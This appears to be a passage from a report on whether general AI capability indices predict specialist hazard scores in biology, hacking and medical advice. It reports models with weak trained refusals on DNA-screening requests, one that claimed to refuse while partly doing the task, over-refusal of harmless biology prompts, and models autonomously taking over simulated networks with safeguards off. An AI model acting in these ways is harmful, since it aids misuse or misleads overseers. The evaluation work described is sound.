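If specialist scores rise whenever general ability does, an inexpensive general index might replace the specialist tests. The two have risen together for several years. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* tracks 27 models on eight tests, including WMDP's biology questions and the text-only part of VCT. The best score on the VCT questions more than quadrupled in about three years. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk about SecureBio's work, Cai showed scores rising across a collection of biology tests. Scores are still rising on SecureBio's public dashboard, which covers more than three years and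 nine companies.

Someone who had watched only a general index during that period would have correctly expected models to become much better at virology. They would not have known when a model overtook the virologists, though, because an index score of 40 or 50 does not by itself show how a model compares with people. According to VCT results, models passed the test's median expert in February 2024. Once testers have matched a few index scores to VCT scores, the index could provide reasonable estimates for later models, as long as developers did not change how they trained them.

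Scores on the biology tests have not moved together from one release to the next. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* puts that model about nine points above GPT-5.5 on WCB, but only about two points above the version of GPT-5.5 that the biologists had tested in April on VCT. With GPT-6.2 Astra, the VCT score rose while the WCB score fell. No single score for general ability, or even for biology, could have predicted both patterns.

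The uneven results could matter for choosing safeguards. If a model improves on HPCT, which concerns especially dangerous pathogens, but gets worse at routine molecular biology, an average of the two might show no change. The changes in Astra's results were too small to justify a different decision about its release. Refusals and the particular questions in each test could explain most of the unevenness, and nothing in the published summary rules that out.

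The biology tests provided useful reassurance. GPT-6.2 Astra's five-point gain on a general index came with a gain of only about three points on VCT, whereas Kimi K3.1 Pro's five-point gain in programming had come with a far larger one in hacking. The five-point gains are on different scales, so they are not equivalent, but neither would have shown on its own whether a dangerous skill had risen sharply or barely changed. The specialist tests did show this, and in biology the results were a reason not to treat a more capable model as much more hazardous.

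### The missing refusals

The most serious problem SecureBio found concerned the DNA screening task and did not show up in any of these scores. Earlier pre-release models with their outer classifiers switched off, including GPT-6 Astra, had refused every request in the test because of their own training. The first such variant of GPT-6.2 Astra refused 2.1% of them.

| Variant of GPT-6.2 Astra | Outer classifiers | Requests refused |
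|---|---|---:|
| Railfree (no trained refusals) | Off | 0% |
| Early variant | Off | 2.1% |
| Updated variant | Off | 100% |
| Three variants with full production safeguards | On | 100% |

On this task, the early variant behaved almost as if it had not been trained to refuse. In some cases it replaced the dangerous sequence in the request with a harmless one and then kept helping. This lowers the immediate risk, but the biologists pointed out that the same help might work with a dangerous sequence. A grader without expertise in biology could easily have counted those responses as safe.

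After the biologists reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The problem had not reached the public, because the variants with production safeguards blocked the task throughout the assessment.

The biologists argue that weaknesses in the model's trained refusals matter even if the classifiers currently stop every harmful request, because attackers might get past the classifiers with a jailbreak and a developer might switch them off for trusted customers. If the classifiers missed 2% of harmful requests, a model that refused everything reaching it would answer none of them. A model that refused only 2.1% of what reached it would answer about 1.96% of all harmful requests, almost as many as a model with no trained refusals.

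The updated variant's perfect score is good evidence of improvement on this task but weaker evidence about the model's refusals in general, because it comes from the same test that exposed the failure. A developer who fixes a reported problem may change only how the model responds to that kind of request, so evaluators also need tests that cover many topics.

No capability test could have detected the missing refusals. The railfree variant's score of 69.8% measures how well the model can do the task when nothing restrains it, and would have been the same whether the ordinary variants refused all requests or none. That score had fallen slightly since GPT-6 Astra, which might have reassured anyone following it. The model had improved at most things on the Intelligence Index, but that gives no reason to expect it to refuse less. Specialist and general scores both measure ability, so neither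 would reveal a failure of safeguards, even if the two were perfectly correlated.

This case therefore mainly supports testing what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. It is poor evidence that specialist capability tests detect hazards that general ones miss. Specialists were still essential for recognizing screening as a weak point worth testing, writing realistic requests and judging whether a partly redirected answer was still dangerous.

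### BioTIER

Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, describe a broader test of refusals, which SecureBio included in the Astra assessment. Fifteen specialists with PhDs wrote 542 prompts, and each prompt went through three rounds of expert review. They fall into three tiers:

- 249 prompts concern the narrow set of topics that could contribute to a catastrophe. Models should refuse these to all ordinary users.
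- 149 concern research that is valuable but open to misuse. Models should answer these only for verified researchers.
- 144 concern harmless biology, including innocent questions about alarming subjects. Models should answer these for everyone.

The first two tiers are scored together by the share of hazardous prompts that a model refuses, and the third by the share of harmless prompts that it answers. Both scores are necessary because a model that refused every biology question would get a perfect score on the hazardous prompts.

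The researchers ran each prompt ten times on each of 52 models. When a model answered, three smaller models voted on whether the answer contained the substance of what the user had requested. Refusal rates for hazardous prompts ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3%. Most of the harmless prompts it refused bordered on dangerous topics.

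General ability would not have reliably predicted these results. OpenAI's GPT-5 refused 73.4% of the hazardous prompts, and the later GPT-5.5 refused 67.2%. GPT-5 nano, the smallest of its generation, refused more than the larger GPT-5 mini. Anthropic's larger models refused far more than its small Claude Haiku 4.5, but Marshall and colleagues attribute this to the company's policy of putting its strongest protections on its most capable models.

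Sorting prompts by topic also revealed a gap that an overall score would hide. One topic, which the researchers do not name for safety reasons, accounted for more than 40% of the hazardous prompts that the four strictest models answered when they should have refused. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt on that topic.

BioTIER measures whether a model answers a prompt but not whether the answer is correct, which is the opposite of VCT's limitation. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered about 95% of the hazardous prompts, but some of its answers may have been useless. A model is most dangerous when it is both able and willing to help, so a high VCT score and a low BioTIER refusal score are more worrying together than either is alone. BioTIER's prompts are direct requests without jailbreaks, so a high refusal score does not show that a determined user would fail to get an answer.

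Counting refusals can also be misleading because a model may say it cannot help and then do part of the task anyway. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 sometimes did this in a separate test of protein design. On one planning task, it made such a statement in every run and still earned credit. BioTIER's graders guard against this by ignoring warnings and disclaimers and checking whether the response contains the requested information.

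Refusal rates can also change after a model's release. Marshall and colleagues repeated the test on four models within weeks of the original runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of hazardous prompts rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while GPT-5.5's fell from 67.2% to 52.3% and Grok 4.20's from 80.2% to 68.0%. Claude Opus 4.8's rate held steady. Almost all of Gemini's refusals in the second run came from outer filters, which had produced none in the first. This suggests that Google had strengthened the filters without changing the model itself.

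SecureBio now runs BioTIER regularly on released models. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the harmless prompts on 29 October and 56.7% a week later, while still refusing almost all the hazardous ones. Grok 4.7's refusals of hazardous prompts fell from 88.5% in early October to about 80% in early November. Both changes came from the outer filters after release, so a pre-release assessment could not have detected them.

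## Hacking ability and general scores over time

At the start of 2026, no AI model had got all the way through the UK AI Security Institute's simulated company network, which was small and poorly defended. By December, two models had taken over a well-defended one without human help. General scores rose during the same months, but they were little help in predicting when models would be able to do this.

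### What a cyber range measures

A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which people or AI models can practise attacks without harming anyone. The AI Security Institute (AISI) places a model on the network and gives it a goal, such as taking over the whole network. The model must find a route to the goal and carry out every stage itself. AISI records how many stages the model completes and whether it reaches the goal.

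A quiz such as WMDP tests whether a model can recognise a correct statement about security, and scores on its hacking questions correlate closely with general ability. A cyber range also tests whether a model can plan, notice failures, try alternatives and keep track of what it has learned. Failing one stage of a range can block all the later ones, whereas a wrong answer in a quiz loses only one point.

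Capture-the-flag exercises fall in between. In each one, a model must break into a small practice system and retrieve hidden text. They require real skill, but each is a separate puzzle with a known solution, so a model can do well on them and still fail to link several weaknesses together.

### AISI's results from April to December

The simulated attack on AISI's small network, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and takes human professionals about 20 hours, according to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*. Claude Opus 4.6, previously the best model, completed 16 steps on average. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April and released only to a limited group, averaged 22 steps and finished the whole attack in three of ten attempts.

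AISI soon tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that it completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no model had beaten before, in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten. With so few attempts, Mythos Preview's rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be luck, but the Cooling Tower result also suggests that the newer version was better. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* points out that a model can improve without changing its name. An index with a single entry for Mythos Preview would not show the improvement.

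AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity agency. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the hardest, Zero Energy, as a company network whose security design had passed a review and which had no deliberately planted route in. A model had to find weaknesses that the designers had overlooked, rather than a chain of weaknesses arranged for it to find, as in The Last Ones.

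AISI tested three OpenAI models on the Zero Energy cyber range. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never succeeded. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth (EconoTimes, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168. AISI had expected the range to hold out "for a lot longer" (Shanklin, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, 2026).

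Several features of the test made success easier than it would be against a real company. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the models ran with their hacking safeguards switched off, so the results do not show what an ordinary customer could get them to do. Nobody was defending the network during the attack. A setup mistake also gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended.

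The setup mistake weakens any claim about how a model would fare starting from outside a hardened network, but it matters less for comparing the models. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same extra access, its failures show that the access alone was not enough to succeed. The lack of defenders is probably the bigger limitation, since a real security team might notice an intruder and cut it off. Even so, the NCSC responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*.

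### General scores beside the range results

The table below uses the Epoch Capabilities Index for every model that has a score. The scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 come from data that Epoch AI downloaded on 1 September. Those for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra come from Lee's slightly later comparison in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Epoch AI recalculates every score when it adds new results, which is why GPT-5.6 Sol has 162 here but had 161.1 on 1 September.

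| Model (2026 release) | General index | Range | Complete takeovers |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | 155 | The Last Ones | None |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested (April) | No score | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | No score | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 (April) | 159 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 162 | Zero Energy | None |
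| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 166 | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | Released after these data | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Within each range, models with higher general scores did better, so the index ranked them correctly. It was much less useful as a warning. GPT-6 Astra scored four points more than GPT-5.6 Sol. The best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so four points is between three and four months of ordinary progress.

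GPT-6 Astra's score was also almost exactly what the trend predicted. Epoch AI had fitted a straight line to the scores of record-setting models up to June, and that line predicted a score of 165.3 on 3 September, the day OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra. Nothing in its score distinguished it from the previous dozen record-holders, none of which AISI had reported breaking into a hardened network.

Another general index showed no progress on the day of the announcement. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol a score of 61 on its Intelligence Index, and put GPT-6 Astra only two points ahead on its index of coding agents. Within a week, a revised Intelligence Index put GPT-6 Astra six points ahead. The models had not changed, so a regulator's impression of GPT-6 Astra would have depended on which version of the index was current.

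Two scores are missing for Mythos Preview, the model that caused the most concern about hacking in the spring. Epoch AI gives a general score only to models with results on at least four benchmarks, and a model that few outsiders can use may not have them. Epoch AI's hacking index draws on extra benchmarks, so the public had a hacking score for Mythos Preview but no general score.

Anthropic had its own general score, which it produced by adapting Epoch AI's method to hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. According to the online reference entry *Epoch AI*, the two sets of scores are not comparable because Anthropic's data overlaps too little with public data. On Anthropic's score, progress sped up with Mythos Preview to between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier rate, depending on where the company placed the bend in the trend line. The general score did pick up a real change, but the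 estimate was imprecise because few benchmarks were hard enough for the model, and the change appeared only once the model existed.

### Why models cross thresholds suddenly

A small improvement in a model's reliability at each step can greatly raise its chance of completing a long attack. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and a model must get each of them right the first time. If it succeeds at each step 95% of the time, it will complete the attack in about 19% of its attempts (0.95^32). At 99%, it will complete the attack in about 72% of them, though its score on a quiz would rise by only four points.

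The calculation only illustrates the effect, because real models can often retry a failed step and some steps are much harder than others. But The Last Ones shows something similar. Between Claude Opus 4.6 and the first version of Mythos Preview, the average number of completed steps rose from 16 to 22, while complete attacks went from none to three in ten. Before the first complete attack, only the step count gave some warning that models were getting close.

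The formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index helps explain why a general score could not provide the missing warning. A model's expected score on a test changes most when its ability, C, is near the test's difficulty, D. C therefore can't predict success without D, and nobody can estimate D until some model has at least partly succeeded. Before September, people could infer only that Zero Energy's difficulty was above 162, GPT-5.6 Sol's score. At the usual pace of progress, a model would have succeeded within weeks if the difficulty was 163, but only after about another year if it was 176.

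The results now place the difficulty of taking over Zero Energy between 162 and 166, assuming that a single number describes hacking ability well enough. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has a general score of 164, in the middle of that range, so the score gives almost no indication of whether the model could take over Zero Energy with its safeguards off. Fable 5.1 leads GPT-6 Astra on Epoch AI's software engineering index, 167 to 164, which might suggest that it could. This remains a guess until AISI tests other companies' models, as it expects to do.

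Tests that score partial success give more warning. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, runs CyScenarioBench, which requires models to complete whole attack scenarios. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the average success rate rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) lists results for earlier models, and Irregular confirmed to Epoch AI that the figures from different companies were comparable.

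| Model | General index | CyScenarioBench |
|---|---:|---:|
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 153 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 158 | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 162 | 27% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 59% |

General scores predicted results on this test quite well. The odds of success nearly doubled between Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, whose general scores were 3.3 points apart in the 1 September data. At that rate, another four points on the general score would have raised the success rate from 27% to about 44%. The actual rate was 59%, 15 percentage points above the forecast. Two models are a weak basis for a forecast, but an evaluator using this one would have expected a large rise.

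But that forecast needs CyScenarioBench results for the earlier models. An evaluator can use the general index to estimate roughly how far a specialist score is likely to move only when there are already specialist scores to start from. Even a good forecast of the success rate on CyScenarioBench would not have shown that GPT-6 Astra would go from never taking over Zero Energy to always doing so.

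Progress was also uneven within hacking. In FrontierCyber, Irregular's other main test, models try to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on tasks Irregular classes as easy, from 15% to 30% on medium tasks, and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any task in the most difficult group. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard tasks than on the easy ones, so the difficulty labels, which presumably reflect human judgement, are only a rough guide to how hard tasks are for models.

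Specialist tests can also produce late warnings. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, it had already classed the model as "Critical" for hacking, the first to reach that level. Mathrubhumi describes the level as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in hardened systems without step-by-step human guidance. AISI's Zero Energy results support OpenAI's rating, but anyone outside the company who waited for them to be published would have learned of the danger almost three months after the announcement.

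### Where Mythos Preview's hacking ability came from

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it wrote that it had not explicitly trained the model to have these hacking skills. It called them "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy" and said the same improvements made the model better at repairing software.

This supports the view that hazards rise with general ability. If hacking skill comes from coding well and being able to work alone for hours, a company that improves those abilities will also make its model better at hacking, even if it doesn't want to. The slope b in the equation relating hazard scores to general scores would then be large. That would also fit Moonshot's experience with Kimi K3.1 Pro, where leaving out hacking material removed only a small part of the model's gain.

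However, Anthropic is describing its own model, and no experiment backs up its statement. A company can avoid training a model on hacking exercises and still train it on large amounts of code and text about security. To separate the two influences, Anthropic would have to train a second version without that material and compare the two versions.

Even if Anthropic is right, knowing the cause is not enough to work out how large b is or when a model will pass a given threshold, so models still have to be tested. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, by Cheng, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), calls Mythos Preview's ability to write exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) "a step-change over previous frontier models". The researchers were most concerned that the model could combine its findings into a complete attack. A steady rise in general ability apparently produced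 this abrupt rise in exploit-writing ability.

Epoch AI tried to measure how abrupt the rise in hacking ability was by combining about fifteen hacking benchmarks into a single index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in the same month, was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. If both models owed their hacking ability to general progress, that progress put Mythos Preview further ahead of the trend than GPT-5.5, though the intervals overlap and the true difference could be small.

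The specialist tests almost failed to show this difference. Some commentators had argued that GPT-5.5 was as good as Mythos Preview, partly because they were looking at an early version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored near the maximum on many of the benchmarks then in use. Newer, harder benchmarks showed a gap between them. When models score near the maximum on a hacking test, a large residual, e, will look small, so anyone who compares a general score with a hacking score needs to check for this first.

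Epoch AI was much less sure that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws, because no public test of that skill was hard enough. General scores could not have settled the question either. Epoch AI looked instead at the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations, which was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models for this sort of search, so the rise may reflect how hard people were looking. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited program that other AI tools had already checked.

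### How far open-weight models lag in hacking

Open-weight models matter for hacking because users can remove their safeguards. If these models trailed the leading closed models by a fixed amount of time, a government could use that lag to estimate how long defenders have to prepare. The lag in general scores would be useful for this only if it matched the lag in hacking ability.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the best open-weight model on its hacking index in mid-October, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the score the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. In May, Epoch AI had estimated that open-weight models had trailed closed ones in general capability by an average of four months since January. Because the two estimates were made five months apart, the difference between them could reflect a change in the lag over that time as much as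 any difference between hacking and general ability.

The general and hacking measurements closest in time are both from July. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July, scored 157.3 on the general index. The first closed model to pass that level was GPT-5.4 Pro in early March, so the general lag was a little over four months. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two other open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The hacking lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

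These figures make the hacking lag look somewhat longer than the general lag, but much of the difference arises because they come from different models. The best open-weight model in general was not the best at hacking. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest hacking ability of any open-weight model when it came out, though it was well behind the strongest closed American models. Kimi K3 was stronger in general but had done poorly on the US government's simulated network. GLM-5.2 scored only 152.0 on the general index, a level a closed model had first passed in November 2025, almost seven months before GLM-5.2's release. GLM-5.2's general lag was therefore at the long end of AISI's range for hacking.

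Benchmark tuning may account for some of the rest. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimise more aggressively for well-known benchmarks, which would make their general lag look shorter than it is. Ranges are harder to tune for, especially when the tester keeps the details private.

The choice of lag would have changed when a government expected a downloadable model with hacking ability similar to that of Mythos Preview, which was announced in April. The general lag of four months points to August, and the hacking lag of six to seven months to October or November. A week after Epoch AI's October estimate, Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which did about as well on AISI's ranges as a closed model from June, a lag of between four and five months. This single release shortened the hacking lag by about two months, so even a specialist estimate needs frequent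 updating.

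## Expert-graded tests of medical and other professional advice

Models' knowledge of viruses and hacking is dangerous mainly because someone might misuse it, but models can also harm people who ask for help in good faith by giving them bad advice. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) cites surveys suggesting that two thirds of American physicians use language models and that one in five routinely asks them for a second opinion. These models do very well on medical exams, so a hospital might assume that a high exam or general capability score means safe advice.

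### How specialists graded possible treatments

Wu and colleagues built the NOHARM benchmark from electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist about a patient. They narrowed 16,399 consultations to 4,356 that were recent and had a reply, from which three physicians picked 149 candidates. A case went into the benchmark only if every specialist who reviewed it approved. The final benchmark has 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties. The cases keep much of the uncertainty of real questions, although the researchers made minor changes or filled in missing details in 61% of them.

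For each case, the researchers compiled a list of actions a doctor might take, such as ordering a test, prescribing a drug or sending the patient to a specialist. Eight language models suggested 17,278 actions, good and bad. After merging duplicates, the researchers had 4,249, or about 42 per case. Three doctors from a panel of 29 independently rated each action, producing 12,747 ratings.

The doctors rated each action on a nine-point scale, according to whether its expected benefit outweighs its expected harm. Low scores mean that the action is inappropriate, middle scores that its value is uncertain, and high scores that it is appropriate. The score also reflects how badly a mistake could harm the patient, based on the World Health Organization's definitions of mild, moderate and severe harm. A mistake here means either taking an inappropriate action or leaving out an appropriate one. An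 error counts as severe only if all three doctors rated it that way. The three doctors' scores were within two points of each other for 95.5% of the actions they considered appropriate or inappropriate.

The researchers give an uncomplicated urinary tract infection as one example. The doctor should order a urine test, start a standard antibiotic such as nitrofurantoin, and tell the patient which symptoms warrant a return visit. Advanced imaging, opioids for the pain, and an emergency department visit would be inappropriate.

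Suppose a model recommends only nitrofurantoin and a CT scan. The antibiotic is right, though an equally good alternative would also have counted. The scan is an error of commission, meaning the model recommended something it shouldn't have. The missing urine test and advice about symptoms are errors of omission.

In the first version of the study, a mild error costs 1 point, a moderate error 5 and a severe error 25. The points for each case add up to a maximum of 25, and the safety score is

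safety = 1 − (points / 25)

If the doctors had rated the scan and the missing advice as mild errors and the missing urine test as a moderate one, the model would have lost 7 points and scored 72% on this case. A single severe error would reduce the score to zero, however good the rest of the advice was.

### How often the advice could cause severe harm

Wu and colleagues published the first version in December 2025 and revised it in July 2026, adding 1,000 variants of the original cases. They also changed the scoring and tested a different set of models, so the columns below do not show a trend.

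| | First version | Revised version |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tasks | 100 | 1,100 |
| Cases with a potentially severe error | 8.7% to 22.2% | 2.9% to 24.6% |
| The same, for always recommending nothing | 29% | 37% |
| Omissions as a share of severe errors | 77% | Over 80% |

These errors could have caused severe harm, but no patient received the advice. Even so, the best and worst models in the revised version differ more than eightfold, which matters to anyone choosing between them.

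A doctor who only offered reassurance would never order a harmful drug, but would make severe errors in more cases than any of the models did. In the first version, the two weakest models made more severe errors in total, about 40 each across the 100 cases compared with 29 for doing nothing, but their errors were concentrated in fewer cases.

The models' high share of omissions is partly a result of the test's design. A program that picked actions at random from the lists would also make most of its severe errors by omission, about 64% in the first version. The models' share is clearly higher, at 77%.

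Saying nothing is often the safest response when a biologist tests whether a model will help with a dangerous pathogen, but a model that says too little to a doctor may leave out the test that would have caught a serious illness. OpenAI's o3-mini, for example, was the least likely of all the models in the first version to recommend actions of uncertain value, but it also gave a complete set of the most important recommendations least often, in only 28% of cases.

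Models with a moderate amount of this restraint were the safest. When Wu and colleagues changed the prompt to make GPT-5 less restrained, its advice became safer. The same kind of change made Gemini 2.5 Flash, which already made many recommendations, less safe. Models therefore differ in safety partly because of how much they tend to say, as well as because of what they know about medicine.

The researchers also gave 30 of the cases to ten internal medicine physicians, who could use the internet and medical references but not AI. The best model scored about 10 percentage points higher than the physicians on safety, and the weakest scored about 19 points lower. The physicians were generalists, and each case was a question that another generalist had found hard enough to send to a specialist, so the result does not show that any model is safer than a specialist.

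Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they score omissions strictly. A model gets only one reply, so anything it might have asked about or left for a follow-up visit counts as missing. This probably makes the absolute error rates too high, though it affects comparisons between models less. They also treat most actions as independent, but real treatment decisions often depend on the result of an earlier test. The ratings reflect practice at academic hospitals, and the test uses puzzling outpatient cases, so the results may have little bearing on emergencies or routine visits.

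The test may also be biased because the researchers tested several of the eight language models that had suggested the actions. A useful action that none of the eight suggested may be missing from the list, and no model would then lose points for omitting it.

Expert grading takes a lot of labour. *No-Harm-Jury* (Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa, 2026) instead uses a jury of five language models to score the harm in medical answers. The models' scoring patterns differed greatly, and one scored social harm at about twice the jury's average. Taking the median of the five scores limits the influence of any one model but would not correct a mistake that most of them share, so the jury's scores need to be checked against physicians' ratings.

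### Whether benchmark scores predict safe advice

The first version of NOHARM compares models' advice with their scores on five public benchmarks. Four are general: ARC-AGI (visual puzzles), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions) and LMArena (users' votes). The fifth, MedQA, has questions modeled on the American medical licensing exam.

Wu and colleagues correlated each benchmark with three measures of the advice. Safety is the score worked out above, completeness is the share of cases in which a model recommended every highly appropriate action, and restraint is a model's tendency to avoid actions of uncertain value. Only three of the 15 correlations were statistically significant. Safety correlated with LMArena (0.64) and GPQA-Diamond (0.61), and restraint correlated with MedQA (0.51). No benchmark correlated significantly with completeness.

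The abstract gives the range 0.61 to 0.64 for "existing AI and medical knowledge benchmarks", but both figures come from general benchmarks. MedQA, the medical exam, did not significantly predict safety. One likely reason is that leading models already score near the top of it. Another is that a model taking the exam chooses from listed options, while a model answering a doctor's question has to think of everything that matters.

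Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. A correlation of 0.64 gives 41%, which leaves 59% of the variation in safety unexplained. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.875 between general ability and hazardous biology knowledge, which leaves only 23% unexplained.

A more practical way to read these numbers is to imagine a hospital choosing between two models at random from the population. If both scores follow normal distributions with correlation r, the chance that the model with the higher general score also gives safer advice is

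chance = ½ + arcsin(r) / π

with the angle in radians. For a correlation of 0.64 the chance is about 72%, compared with 84% for 0.875 and 50% for a coin toss. The general score helps, but the hospital would pick the less safe model more than a quarter of the time.

Ren and colleagues' models ranged from tiny to very large, while all but one of the models in NOHARM's first version came out within about a year of each other. This narrower range would by itself lower the correlation. If general ability varied a little under half as much among NOHARM's models as among Ren and colleagues', a relationship as tight as theirs would also produce a correlation of 0.64. The lower correlation therefore does not show that medical safety is much less tied to general ability than hazardous knowledge is.

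The estimates are also imprecise. Even if all 31 models had an LMArena rating, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.64 would run from about 0.37 to 0.81. Picking out the significant correlations from 15 comparisons also tends to overstate their size.

The case against relying on general scores is clearer in individual models. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest safety score in the first version, at 69.5%. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, was stronger in general but only average for safety among non-OpenAI models, because it left out more of what patients needed. A hospital that upgraded because of general benchmarks would have received less safe advice. Model size, age and reasoning ability did not predict safety either, after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

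Nobody designed LMArena or GPQA-Diamond to measure medical safety, so it is hard to say that they missed a hazard. MedQA is a better example of a test that did. It covers medicine, and developers have cited results on it as evidence of medical ability, yet its scores did not show which models' advice was most likely to cause harm. The important difference here is between answering exam questions and giving complete advice about a real patient, rather than between general and medical subject matter.

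### Clinical tools and general models

Some companies sell AI tools for doctors. These typically let a language model look up relevant passages in a library of medical references before it answers. In the revised version of NOHARM, such tools outperformed general models, so the old question of whether specialised or general systems perform better is still open in medicine.

The first version had shown a smaller advantage. LiSA 1.0, a tool from the medical publisher AMBOSS, produced complete recommendations in 67% of cases, the highest share of any system. It was also among the best at avoiding severe errors, but several general models did about as well, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a better overall safety score. Only two of the seven companies that Wu and colleagues approached offered the access they needed, so their results may not represent the market.

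Part of the clinical tools' later advantage arose because general models needed instructions about how to answer to perform at their best, and the clinical tools did not. The tools were also less affected when the researchers altered the cases. A doctor who types a question into a clinical tool without special instructions will benefit from both advantages, but a hospital could reduce the gap by writing careful prompts for a general model.

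A medical library, like other specialised tools, would leave the model's general score about the same but make its advice safer. In the equation h = a + bG + e, with h now measuring harmful advice, a model with the library would have a negative residual. A hospital relying on general scores would therefore overestimate the model's risk, an unusual error for a general test.

Medical specialisation can also make a model more dangerous. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that some models with extra medical training gave unsafe answers to requests about poisoning, overdoses and similar dangers far more often than general models did. Retraining a model on medical text is a different kind of specialisation from having it look up references, and it can damage the model's refusals in ways that a test of ordinary consultations might not detect.

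### Laboratory hazards

*LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tests advice about accidents in biology, chemistry and physics laboratories. It has 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 descriptions of laboratory work. For each description, a model has to list the hazards or predict what would happen if someone took a particular unsafe step. Experts prepared the questions with help from GPT-4o, and another language model graded the written answers.

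In one scenario, students heat flammable solvents in open containers on hot plates. GPT-4o warned about fire several times in different words, but did not mention that the students could burn themselves on the containers or become ill from the vapour. As in NOHARM, the advice was reasonable but incomplete.

GPT-4o answered 86.6% of the text-only multiple-choice questions correctly. When asked to list hazards, no model covered more than 70% of what the experts wanted. The two percentages are on different scales, so their difference doesn't measure how much harder the second task is. All the models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are also a poor guide to how current models would perform.

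The researchers concluded that larger and newer models do not reliably give safer advice. In their most striking example, GPT-4o mini scored highest at listing hazards, ahead of both the larger GPT-4o and the newer o3-mini. This looks like a clear case in which general ability failed to predict safety.

However, GPT-4o mini also wrote longer lists, and the scoring rewarded every correct hazard without penalising irrelevant ones. When Zhou and colleagues required every model to name exactly three, five or ten hazards, GPT-4o and o3-mini consistently outperformed GPT-4o mini. The general ranking had been right for these three models, and the specialist test had ranked them wrongly because of its scoring. Among models from the French company Mistral, a smaller model kept its advantage under the same limits, so list length does not explain every reversal.

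Writing more is less likely to raise a model's score on NOHARM, because the test deducts points for inappropriate recommendations. In its first version, the number of actions a model recommended did not correlate significantly with the number of harmful errors it made. Researchers who use an expert-designed test to show that general scores are misleading should first check that models cannot raise their specialist scores by writing more.

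In the laboratory tests, giving models passages from official safety documents lowered most of their scores. The researchers suspect that accurate but only loosely relevant text distracted the models. The success of clinical tools probably depends on finding the right passage and using it well, not just on having a reference library.

### Teaching

Education provides the most direct comparison, because one team gave the same models a general test and several specialist ones. Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ELBench*, tested nine models on four sets of tasks:

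- General capability covers school and university subjects, mathematics and following instructions.
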